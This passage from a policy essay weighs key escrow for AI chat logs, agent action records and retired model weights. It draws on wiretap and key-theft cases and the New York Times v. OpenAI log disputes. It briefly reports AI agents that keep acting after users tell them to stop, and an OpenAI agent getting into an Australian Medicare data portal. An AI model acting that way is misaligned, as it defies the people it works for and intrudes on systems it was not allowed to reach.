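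Abelson and colleagues also warned that key holders would become targets, because stealing from one of them could expose a whole company or many thousands of people. Splitting each key would reduce the danger but at least double the holders' costs. Insiders could abuse their positions for money or under threat of blackmail. The complexity of these systems would also lead to mistakes, and the researchers pointed out that even the NSA's design for Clipper had flaws.

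The other main objection to key recovery was that it removes forward secrecy, which protects past conversations by having both sides erase their temporary keys. Key recovery requires someone to keep the means of decrypting a call, so a thief who obtains it can decrypt old recordings too.

Most of the same group returned to the subject in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), after FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron called for access to encrypted messages and phones. They argued that the danger had grown because hundreds of thousands of developers would now have to build and test access features. They added that modern encryption often uses one key both to hide a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so a third party with that key could forge messages as well as read them.

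"Keys Under Doormats" (2015) argued that conflicts between countries might be the greatest obstacle to government access to encrypted data. If a British company had to give Britain access to its messaging service, China could demand the same for users in China. Somebody would have to decide which governments qualified, and companies in one country might refuse to use products whose data another government could read.

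Both reports rely on engineering experience because no government built a system on this scale that could be measured. Neither establishes how much investigators lose without access. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. But those figures cover live interception and predate the encryption that Apple and Google made standard on phones from 2014.

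### The Athens wiretaps

In 2004 and 2005, somebody tapped the mobile phones of about 100 people in Greece, including the prime minister, several ministers and the mayor of Athens. Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* that the intruders used wiretap functions built into Vodafone Greece's telephone switches, the computers that connect calls.

Ericsson, which made the switches, supplied its wiretap system in two parts. One part copied calls to another line. The other let operators enter authorised wiretaps and kept a record that an auditor could compare with the taps actually running. Vodafone had received the copying part with a software upgrade in early 2003 but had not bought the part that kept the records.

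In August 2004, around the start of the Athens Olympics, the intruders installed software that started taps directly, hid them from Vodafone's staff and sent copies of the calls to 14 prepaid phones. Nobody noticed until January 2005, when some text messages failed to arrive and Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate. Ericsson reported the rogue software in March. Vodafone's chief executive had it removed within days, which probably warned the intruders. Vodafone later wiped some access logs during an upgrade and destroyed visitor books under its normal retention policy. A Greek regulator fined the company €76 million.

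Investigators never found any recordings, so nobody knows how many calls the intruders heard, and the intruders' identity is unproved. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) reported that Greece had issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official. It also cited an unnamed former US intelligence official, who said that the NSA had installed equipment with Greek approval to protect the Olympics, then secretly turned it back on after the Games. The NSA's former deputy director would neither confirm nor deny this. Statewatch's *GREECE* reports that a Greek prosecutor later proposed putting the CIA official on trial, but there seems to have been no verdict.

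On that account, a government kept using access that its ally had approved only for the Olympics. The alternative is that outsiders hijacked a function Vodafone was not using. The missing audit system helped the intruders either way, so the Athens case is stronger evidence against unmonitored access than against access in general.

Audits might not stop employees who have permission to use the system. According to Abelson and colleagues, insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, apparently for money.

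### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. They read the mail of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and outside experts, traced the break-in to one stolen key.

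The stolen key was a signing key, so it did not decrypt anything. Microsoft used it to sign the digital passes that show a user has logged in, and the thieves used it to forge passes. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw meant that business email accepted it too. With the key and the flaw, the thieves could open almost any Microsoft Exchange Online account in the world.

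Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when the company stopped after the process was linked to a major outage. It had no automatic warning about keys that were too old. The State Department discovered the intrusion through a detailed access log available only to customers who paid extra.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories about the theft, but when the board reported in March 2024, the company still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It had said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a file created when a system crashed, but it found no such file. Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, so the intrusion may have begun before the earliest date the company identified.

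Although no law required this key and it was not in escrow, the case is evidence that a large, well-funded company can lose a very powerful key without knowing how. Escrow trustees would have an important advantage over Microsoft because they could keep their key shares offline in safes, while Microsoft's servers needed signing keys for everyday logins.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, another hacking group that US officials link to China's government, broke into several American telephone and internet companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2024 that the group had reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. American carriers maintain such systems because of CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law.

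In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The White House later said the hackers had broken into at least nine American companies.

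The agencies did not say that the hackers had used the wiretap equipment to listen to calls. There is also no public proof that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, and officials later warned that the group was entering networks through known flaws in routers and similar equipment. CALEA may therefore have made the theft more damaging without making the break-in easier.

A list of surveillance targets alone can tell a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI has noticed. Abelson and colleagues described an earlier case in which Chinese agents broke into Google's database of surveillance targets. An escrow for AI records would create a similar list of who had asked to open which records, and trustees would need to protect it as carefully as their key shares.

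### The case for controlled access

Investigations that stall because nobody can open a phone usually get less news coverage than security breaches. Supporters of access argue that courts have long authorised searches of homes, safes and filing cabinets, whereas encryption that no one can undo puts some evidence beyond any judge's reach, however serious the crime, and victims are among those harmed. They see the risk of misuse as a reason for strict controls, as it is with other police powers.

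In 2018 the US National Academies published *Decrypting the Encryption Debate*, by a committee of technical, legal and law enforcement experts. The committee proposed questions for judging any access scheme, such as how much it would help investigators, its effects on security and privacy, and how other countries would respond, but neither endorsed nor rejected access. It also heard from three experienced computer scientists and engineers, Ernie Brickell, Ray Ozzie and Stefan Savage, who had begun to work out how access might be made reasonably secure. Their work weakens the claim that every expert considers the problem hopeless, though the committee did not certify any design as safe.

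In 2019, a working group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace urged both sides to abandon absolute positions. Its members included former security officials and longstanding critics of access, among them Susan Landau, who had co-written *Keys under doormats*. The group saw no promising approach for messages in transit and thought data at rest on mobile phones offered the best chance of agreement.

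An investigator normally has to seize a locked phone to get its data, which makes it harder to search millions of people in secret. Access to stored data also need not interfere with the temporary keys that protect live conversations. The Carnegie group concluded that phones were the right place to look for a safe design, but did not conclude that one existed.

Savage's proposal, also published in 2018, requires physical possession of the phone. Each phone would store the means of unlocking it in a protected component. Investigators would have to connect to that component, wait a long time, and supply an authorisation issued by the manufacturer for that phone alone. A remote hacker could not do this, and a thief would have to keep the phone long enough for its owner to notice. The manufacturer would still have to guard the secret used to create the authorisations, and a flaw in the component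 could affect every phone that contained it.

The best practical evidence for escrow comes from companies that keep recovery keys for their own data, such as the encrypted drives of employees' laptops. Many companies do this with no well-known disaster, but they don't always disclose their failures, so this is weaker evidence than a good safety record would be. Even critics of escrow wrote in 2015 that the practice works "tolerably well" for a company, or for a well-regulated industry in one country, but that it could not be extended to the whole world.

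"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption", the critics' 1997 report, contrasts lawful access schemes with key recovery inside a company. In a company, the people who recover a key often know the person asking, the user usually cooperates, and nobody needs an answer within two hours. The critics therefore object mainly to the scale, secrecy and speed of lawful access schemes.

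### Which lessons apply to weights?

On all three counts, escrow for weights looks more like a company's recovery system than like Clipper. A few developers hold the weights of frontier models, and each might make a handful of deposits a year. Requests to open a deposit would be rare, and most could wait days or weeks. Abelson and colleagues argued in 2015 that keeping keys offline or splitting them among several holders would be impractical because police need access quickly. That objection is weak if the trustees have a week to meet.

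Two other objections to earlier escrow schemes apply less well to AI models. Clipper depended on millions of people choosing an expensive product, whereas a regulator could impose escrow on a few developers, for whom the cost would be tiny compared with training a model. A model in service also has no forward secrecy for escrow to remove, because the developer must keep the weights readable anyway.

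But a single failure would do much more harm. A stolen Clipper key would have exposed one device, which its owner could have replaced. Microsoft ended the forged logins by cancelling its stolen signing key in June 2023. Nobody can cancel a stolen copy of a model, and the thief gets the whole model at once, can keep copying it, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Escrow's share of that danger depends on the risk of theft from the developer's own copies. Suppose a model in service has a 5% chance of being stolen from the developer's machines. A 2-of-3 escrow with the 0.12% risk of improper opening calculated earlier would raise the total to about 5.1%, even if the outsider could easily get the encrypted file. Once the developer retires the model and deletes its working copies, the escrowed copy would account for nearly all the remaining risk.

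Rare use also creates risks. The wiretap function in Athens and the old signing key at Microsoft were dangerous partly because nobody was paying attention to them. Trustees who open a deposit once in five years may not notice that a share has gone missing or that someone has changed the software. Regular drills and audits would help, but each drill that decrypts the weights creates another chance to steal them.

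The problem of competing governments applies fully to weights. If the United States could open a deposit, other countries where the developer operates might demand the same right, and frontier weights have military value that most telephone calls lack. Only a few governments could insist, so an agreement is easier to imagine than a worldwide access system for messages, but each government would have more to gain from breaking the agreement.

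### Which lessons apply to logs?

Consumer chat logs resemble the older cases much more closely. They cover huge numbers of people, grow every day and contain private matters that many police forces might want to see. Google received 27,850 requests from US agencies in 2016, or about 76 a day. If an AI company received that many, its trustees could not examine each one carefully. They would be pressed to automate approval and keep their shares online, which would bring back the dangers that the 1997 report described.

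The warning about forged messages also applies to logs, because a trustee who obtained a log's encryption key might be able to alter evidence. An escrow for logs would therefore also need hash commitments.

Many AI providers can already read the logs they keep. Abelson and colleagues warned in 2015 that giving the police automated access to readable data, such as a social network's, would also invite attack and abuse. Escrow need not add that kind of access, and it would reduce the number of people who can read old logs if the provider gave up its own key and only the trustees could open them. For a service like Confer, where only users can open their stored chats, escrow would give others a way to open them, so the old objections would apply almost unchanged.

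The experience of companies that recover their own data applies more directly to logs of what a developer's own staff and agents do inside the company than to any other AI record. The developer is the only custodian, the people requesting access are usually its managers or a regulator, and the company can tell employees in advance that it records their work. The volume of logs may be large, but requests should be few enough for someone to check each one.

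## Should anyone be able to open old logs?

The best-documented dispute over old AI logs comes from a copyright case against OpenAI. Encryption was not an issue, because OpenAI could decrypt its ChatGPT logs throughout. The parties argued about which logs the company had to keep, whether it could search them, and how many uninvolved users' conversations the opposing lawyers could read. Anyone designing an escrow for logs would have to answer the same questions.

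### The ChatGPT logs in court

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles to train its models. Other news organisations brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York combined them. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because these would show how often the chatbot repeated their articles to users, which the parties call regurgitation.

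In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not told her whether it would keep those chats without an order. In *Order*, Wang (2025) therefore directed OpenAI on 13 May to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered chats that users had deleted and those that privacy laws might require OpenAI to delete.

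OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order to preserve user data disregarded the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of people and was not supported by evidence. Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the combined cases, left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

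OpenAI told its customers that the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention. The order stopped OpenAI from deleting logs but did not make it start recording anything, so data it never kept remained unavailable. On 9 October Wang approved an agreement that let OpenAI resume normal deletion for chats from 26 September onwards. The company still had to keep the data it had already set aside and data from accounts the publishers had identified.

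By then the parties were arguing about which logs the publishers could read. OpenAI had tens of billions. In July 2025 the publishers asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, at most one in every thousand it held, and said it would first remove names and other personal information. The publishers accepted but kept the right to ask for more.

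In October OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million chats itself and hand over only those involving the publishers' work (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). Wang rejected this on 7 November and ordered the company to produce the whole sample. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2025) called its privacy concern "simply a pretext". OpenAI (2025) replied that no earlier ruling had dealt with sampling and asked for talks on narrowing the logs to relevant ones. After Wang declined to reconsider, OpenAI told Stein that disclosure on this scale broke the rule that discovery must be proportionate.

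Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. He agreed with her that even chats that repeat no article could be relevant, since they might support OpenAI's defence that its copying was fair use. On privacy, he relied on the small size of the sample, the removal of personal information, and an existing court order restricting what the lawyers could do with the material. OpenAI had cited a ruling about secretly recorded telephone calls, but Stein answered that ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" (quoted in National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026) and that nobody disputed OpenAI's right to hold the logs. He also found no authority that required a judge to choose the least burdensome method.

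The ruling is a weaker precedent than its result suggests. Stein was reviewing a decision about evidence by another judge, Wang, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". He did not have to decide whether Wang had struck the best balance. But his point about voluntary submission would apply to almost anything a person types into a chatbot, and the users whose chats were in the sample had no lawyer in the case.

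In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and told the parties to agree on how to remove personal information from them (order reproduced on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). These 88 million logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They could therefore show how the model behaved without the filter.

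### The accusation that OpenAI destroyed logs

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that:

- OpenAI let more than a million chats chosen for the 20-million sample be deleted, then replaced them with others.
- It replaced another 731,402 chats after what it called a processing error.
- Its first version of the sample contained more than 19 billion redactions.
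- On at least 24 occasions after the *Times* sued, it compressed logs, tens of billions in all, which made them unsearchable.
- It destroyed almost all of its API logs, as well as billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had told ChatGPT not to save.

The two replacement figures add up to at least 1.7 million, or nearly 9% of the sample. Elsewhere the motion gives the total as 10%, or more than two million.

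The publishers also allege that OpenAI considered how to comply with the May 2025 order, decided that it would be hard, and took no steps. The testimony they rely on is blacked out in the public version. OpenAI told its users in June 2025 that it was storing the affected data separately under a legal hold, which is hard to reconcile with the publishers' allegation.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from using the 20-million sample, to find that the logs contain substantial regurgitation, and to tell the jury so. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*, which Crane-Newman wrote for one of the newspapers suing the company. In its formal reply on 14 August, OpenAI denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions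 Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused the publishers of seeking an "end run around proving their case" and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on producing evidence.

The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion by early December. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the larger question of whether training on the articles was fair use was also still open on 2 November.

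OpenAI has used the disputed sample of 20 million chats in its defence. In a brief filed on 23 October, it said that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample and that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the publishers are right about the deletions, OpenAI's own conduct distorted the sample.

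### Stored, searchable and producible

A company that has a log and its key can still be far from able to use the log as evidence. A log is stored if a copy exists, searchable if the company can find it by its contents in a reasonable time, and producible if the company can give it to an outsider in a usable form without revealing more than the court allowed.

According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable "30-day tables", then either deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. The compression doesn't destroy any text, but anyone looking for every chat that quotes a particular article must first retrieve, decompress and index the files, which is a large engineering project for tens of billions of chats.

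Vincent Monaco, the employee who testified for OpenAI on this subject, told the court in May 2025 that the company had no system that could search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say this was untrue, because OpenAI had already built such tools for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to measure and limit regurgitation. A possible innocent explanation is that the Giraffe tools, which ran on prepared collections, might not have worked on the much larger compressed archive. The largest collection had 78 million chats, about 0.2% of the total if OpenAI held 40 billion. But this would not explain why OpenAI did not offer the prepared collections sooner.

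Redacting the logs caused a separate dispute. OpenAI delivered the sample of 20 million logs in December 2025 after running a modified AI redaction tool over it. Wang calculated that there were more than a thousand redactions for each of some 15.4 million logs, and she called the data "unusable". The second version arrived in January, a week before fact discovery closed, but many of the publishers' names and web addresses were still blacked out, so the publishers could not search properly for their own articles. Monaco had estimated that one engineer would need three to four weeks at a fifth of their time, or three to four full working days, to remove personal information from 20 million chats.

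The 78 million chats had been cleaned in a similar way by June 2023. In May 2026 OpenAI told the publishers that this collection had been available to them for over a year, on a machine set up for inspecting training data. The publishers had spent months trying to obtain it, apparently unable to recognise that they already had access to it.

If an escrow held only the keys, the trustees could decrypt the archive but might have no way to search it. They would also need the index, the software to decompress the files, and a tested way of removing personal information. A useful drill would be to place a few invented chats among the real ones and time how long someone takes to find them from a description.

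The index also determines what kind of search is possible. If the trustees could look up logs only by account and date, they could answer a warrant that named a suspect, but nobody could search every user's chats for a phrase. A second index covering the words in every chat would allow the publishers' kind of search, and would also let a government look for everyone who had mentioned a protest. Leaving old logs unindexed protects users from such searches, but it also helps a company avoid finding evidence against itself.

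### What people need old logs for

Misuse spread over many conversations is one reason to keep logs. OpenAI adds the examples of people who coordinate through several accounts or disguise an attack as routine research. It also mentions agents that keep acting after a user tells them to stop. Someone investigating that last failure would need more than a single prompt and response. They would need the user's instruction and the agent's later actions in order, with reliable times.

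Lawsuits over deaths and injuries also depend on logs, though not always on the company's copy. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They had found the conversations on his phone. OpenAI responded that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively, and the company gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. If OpenAI had deleted its copy, neither side could have used it to check the context.

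In a second case, the plaintiff represented the victim rather than the user. In August 2025 a Connecticut man, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. He had posted videos of some conversations online, but the estate said OpenAI would not give it the full history. A victim has no access to an attacker's account, and if Soelberg had held the only key and nobody could have recovered it, no court could have obtained the remaining conversations.

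The need to open old logs is greatest when an agent has acted on outside systems, because the people affected may not know an AI was involved. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, according to the November *Information Age* article "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach".

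After such a breach, the portal's records can show when someone connected and which files they requested. Investigators need the developer's records to learn what instructions the agent had, why it went to the portal, and whether other copies of it tried the same thing. A developer that deleted logs after 30 days would have erased everything from June by 30 July. An Australian investigator who started work in September would have those records only if someone at the company had noticed the incident in time and saved them.

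Microsoft had this problem after the 2023 email intrusion. It normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days, so it was unsure when the break-in had started. In both cases, the party with the strongest reason to investigate did not control when the logs were deleted.

### What old logs expose

Chat logs contain private information about people who never agreed to share it. A user who asks for help with a brother's addiction or a colleague's affair gives the company information about the brother or the colleague. Stein's reasoning about voluntary submission does not apply to those people.

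People can sometimes be identified from logs even after their names are removed. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 customers, replacing each customer's name with a number. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified one of them, a widow in Georgia, from her searches. Chats tend to contain longer and more personal descriptions than searches do. Unlike the readers of AOL's data, the publishers' lawyers are under a court order not to misuse the ChatGPT sample, but the order would not stop someone who stole the sample from misusing it.

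A single mistake can expose logs to thieves. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. The longer a company keeps its logs, the more a thief can get from such a mistake. A user who starts five chats a day would have 150 in logs kept for 30 days and more than 1,800 in logs kept for a year.

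Governments can also use logs against the people whose messages they contain. In 2022 Meta gave police in Nebraska a teenager's Facebook messages to her mother, and prosecutors used them in a case about an illegal abortion. Meta had a valid warrant to comply with and could read the messages, so it had little basis for refusing. A company that keeps readable chats cannot choose which laws governments will use them to enforce, and those laws may change after a user writes a message.

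AI logs also make it possible to search for a user by prompt. In October 2025 *Forbes* reported that US investigators had used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from prompts the user had described to an undercover agent. The investigation concerned child abuse websites, and few people would object to it. Authorities could use the same kind of request to find out who had typed a question about abortion pills or a banned political party. Such requests work only if the company can search its logs by content, which is another reason to decide separately how long to store logs and how long to keep them searchable.

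These risks fall on everyone whose chats the company keeps, while any one log helps in only a few cases. One of those cases may involve a death, so the imbalance does not settle the question. But a company should have to show that a kind of old log helps investigators often enough to justify keeping it for everyone. The copyright case is not a persuasive example of this need, because the publishers could test many of their claims about regurgitation by prompting the models under supervision.

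### Why OpenAI and Anthropic chose differently

In August 2026 the two companies took opposite positions on logs from business customers. The table sets out the terms.

| | OpenAI with zero data retention | Anthropic's strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Eligible API and enterprise customers | Business customers who use those models |
| Retention | None after the request is complete | 30 days |
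| Who can read the content | Automated systems, but not OpenAI's staff | Automated systems and a small group of approved reviewers |
| Main exception | OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | A temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers of Claude Fable 5.2 |

Axios quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company called its retention rule essential but predicted that customers would dislike it and that the company could lose business, especially if competitors did not follow. A company that risks losing business over a safety measure probably believes in it, but that does not prove the measure works. Anthropic has not published figures on how many attacks it caught only because it had the logs.

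A week later, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing as its alternative. The company argued that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with promises they have made to the people they serve. Hospitals and banks are examples. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in this argument, because it was offering what Anthropic's unhappy customers wanted.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that safety systems have to examine multiple conversations together, which requires someone to store those conversations for a while. They disagree about who should store them and whether the developer's staff should ever read them. Anthropic's reviewers can read a suspicious conversation and judge whether an alarm was false. OpenAI's staff see only an automated warning, unless the customer chooses to share more.

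OpenAI's approach has a serious weakness when the customer is the attacker, because the customer holds the content. An honest hospital would preserve it and help an investigation, but a criminal group that had passed the eligibility checks would have a strong reason to destroy it, leaving OpenAI with little more than its warning. In the same case, Anthropic would have up to 30 days of the group's prompts.

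Neither approach is much help to an investigator who arrives after three months. Anthropic chose its retention period to detect attacks in progress, and the logs have normally been deleted by the time a slow inquiry or an injury suit begins.

OpenAI's offer also excludes its consumer plans, whose users perhaps have the most to lose. A company's marketing drafts can therefore get stronger protection than a teenager's conversation about depression. One reason for the difference is that business customers can keep their own records, while most individuals will not. But the 2025 preservation order had the same uneven effect, because it covered consumers' deleted chats but not the customers for whom OpenAI had stored nothing.

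### Keeping logs for a limited time

The simplest compromise is to keep readable logs for a fixed period and then destroy the keys. Each extra month helps with incidents that people discover late, but it also adds another month of everyone's conversations that a thief or a court could take. Keeping logs for 180 days instead of 30 would mean storing about six times as many.

A short retention period can work if someone notices the incident quickly and freezes the relevant logs. This is realistic when the developer's own monitoring detects the attack, but less realistic when the first sign comes from outside, such as when a victim finds a strange login months later. Outsiders would need a way to request a freeze before they could prove their case. A freeze can be much easier to justify than disclosure because the company only has to delay deletion, without anyone reading the logs.

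The freeze also needs to be narrow. Wang's 2025 order covered practically every consumer chat because OpenAI said it could not pick out those that involved the publishers' articles. A company that can freeze the logs from one account, one agent or one afternoon has a better chance of persuading a judge not to freeze them all.

### Keeping a random sample

A random sample can show how often something happens without preserving everyone's chats. OpenAI's 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chats come to 1.2 per million. If OpenAI held 40 billion chats and the sample was representative, about 48,000 would contain a verbatim reproduction. Allowing for sampling error, the number would probably be between 31,000 and 71,000. From the same sample, OpenAI can describe reproduction as extremely rare and the publishers can describe it as tens of thousands of copies.

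The calculation fails if the missing chats differ from the rest. Suppose a million sampled chats had disappeared, and they had repeated articles ten times as often as the others. They would have contained about 12 reproductions, while ordinary replacements would contain about one, so the correct total would be 35 rather than 24. The rate would be almost half again as high but still very low. The billions of chats that the publishers say OpenAI deleted before anyone drew the sample create more uncertainty, because no one can check what was in them.

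An independent custodian could prevent many disputes about replaced chats. It would number the available chats and deposit a fingerprint of the list. A random number that neither side controlled, such as a public lottery result, would then select the sample. If the company later swapped one chat for another, the other side could detect the change by checking the fingerprint.

Random sampling is almost useless for finding a particular event. If a company keeps one chat in every thousand, the chance that it keeps all five chats of an attack is one in 10^15. Keeping every chat from one account in a thousand raises that chance to one in a thousand, but the company would still lose nearly every attack. Random samples are useful for research, measuring error rates and cases like the publishers', but they cannot replace the full logs in an injury suit or a break-in.

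### Letting a neutral party search

OpenAI's October 2025 proposal would have exposed far fewer chats than the order the company received. The proposal's weakness was that OpenAI would have run the search. Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that when one party controls the tools and the rules for what counts as a match, the other cannot check whether the results are complete.

A court-appointed expert could run the search instead. The publishers would propose search terms, OpenAI would supply the logs, and the expert would hand over the matches along with a small random sample of the chats that did not match. The publishers could use the sample to estimate how much the search had missed. The sample would also partly answer Stein's point that unrelated chats may be relevant to fair use, since it would include some of them. The expert could still read everyone's chats, so the search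 would ideally run inside a protected environment that released only the results.

Like any search by fixed questions, this suits a copyright claim better than an inquiry into an agent's strange behaviour.

### Treating agents' actions and private chats differently

Much of what investigators need from an agent's log is a list of its actions, with the time, the tool, the system it contacted and whether the attempt succeeded. A company could keep that list far longer than it keeps conversation text. If an agent took 200 actions on a task and each entry used 500 bytes, the record would be 100 kilobytes. A million such tasks a day would produce 100 gigabytes daily, or 18 terabytes over 180 days, which any large developer could afford to store.

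The company could replace the contents of each action in the record with a fingerprint computed from them and a secret random number. If a stolen file turned up, an investigator could ask the company for that number and check whether the agent had handled the same file. The text itself could go into escrow for a shorter time or stay with the customer. The software that writes the record has to run where the agent cannot change it, because an agent that broke into another system might also be able to alter the evidence.

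This division would help with break-ins such as the one at Medicare. An outside investigator could see from the action list that the agent had reached the portal, even after the prompts were gone. The list would not include the agent's reasons, so the developer would need to preserve the full text as soon as someone identified the incident. Keeping the full text for longer is easier to justify for agents that a developer runs internally, partly because there may be no customer with a second copy.

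The line is harder to draw in consumer products. A chatbot acts as an agent when a person asks it to book an appointment at a fertility clinic, and even a bare list of the sites it visited would reveal something private. A sensible rule would therefore depend on the kind of system the agent acted on and the harm the agent could do, rather than on whether the company markets the product as an agent.

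Chats that only the user can decrypt need another arrangement for cases like the Raines'. Apple lets customers name a "legacy contact" who can open much of their account after they die, and an AI company could offer the same for these chats. This would be a form of escrow in which the user chooses the trustee. It would help families who want to understand a death, but it would help the estate of a victim like Suzanne Adams only if her attacker had chosen a contact willing to cooperate.

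### Escrowing only flagged records

The narrowest escrow would hold only records that an automated system had flagged as possible evidence of serious harm. Developers already treat such records separately. Under its 2025 consumer terms, for example, Anthropic could keep chats for up to two years if its systems flagged them as violations, much longer than it could keep ordinary deleted chats. An escrow would put independent trustees, rather than the developer, in control of the flagged records.

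The amount of data in escrow depends mainly on false alarms. Suppose a service handles 100 million chats a day and 1,000 of them, or one in 100,000, involve serious misuse. A detector that catches 90% of the harmful chats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would send about 900 harmful chats and 100,000 harmless ones to escrow each day. More than 99% of the escrowed chats would be harmless, although escrow would hold only about one in a thousand of all chats.

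A flagged chat may mean little without the ones before it, so the system might also save all of that account's chats from the previous 30 days. At five chats a day, each flag would add about 150 chats, and the escrow would receive around 15 million chats a day, or about 15% of all traffic. If a second check reduced false alarms to 0.001% without dropping any of the harmful chats, the escrow would receive about 285,000 chats a day. The privacy of a flagged-only escrow therefore depends on how accurate the second check is, and that check requires a person or a program to read the flagged chats.

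Flagging also leaves the choice of evidence to the company that the evidence may incriminate. A developer could lower the detector's sensitivity to save money, or never build a category for a harm it had not foreseen. A safety detector designed in 2023 to find weapons and child abuse would not have saved chats that repeated newspaper articles or encouraged a delusion. The trustees could reduce this problem by choosing some of the categories themselves and testing the detector with invented cases. They could also keep a small random sample of unflagged chats to estimate what the detector misses, but that sample would almost never contain the chat that a particular family or investigator needed.

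## Should anyone be able to recover model weights?

A log shows what a model did on one occasion, but someone with the weights can find out what it would do on others, even years after the developer retired it.

Storing retired weights costs almost nothing. At about a dollar per terabyte per month, a typical price for cloud archive storage, a two-terabyte model costs $24 a year. Keeping the model available to customers would take at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost about $290,000 a year at an illustrative $3 per chip per hour. A court that wanted to run the model for one week would pay about $5,500. The main argument against keeping old weights is therefore the danger of theft and misuse.

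### Testing what an old model did

Adam Raine talked to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. In a case like his family's, an expert could give the preserved model the recorded conversation many times and count how often it answers the same way. If a harmful answer appeared in 3 of 1,000 attempts, the true rate would probably be between 0.06% and 0.9%. A million similar conversations could then produce between about 600 and 9,000 such answers.

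Only a log, not a rerun of the model, can show what the model told a particular user. But an expert can use the weights to help check the log, by calculating how likely the model was to produce the recorded answer. If the answer was extremely unlikely, someone may have altered the log, or a different version of the model may have produced it.

The expert would need the right version of the model. OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times, and in April 2025 it withdrew one update within days because it made the model too flattering. A developer that kept only a model's final version could not test a short-lived version like that.

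Access to weights also makes copyright tests more sensitive. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would continue a passage word for word. This is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each correct token (a word or part of a word), so a model that gives each of 50 correct tokens a 98.6% chance will reproduce the whole passage about half the time. The team found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time.

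If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a given passage, someone with only a chat window would need about a million attempts, on average, to get one copy. Calculating that probability from the weights takes a single pass through the model. A developer that doesn't release its weights could run the calculation on its own machines and hand over only the probabilities, if it still had the weights.

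### Promises to keep weights

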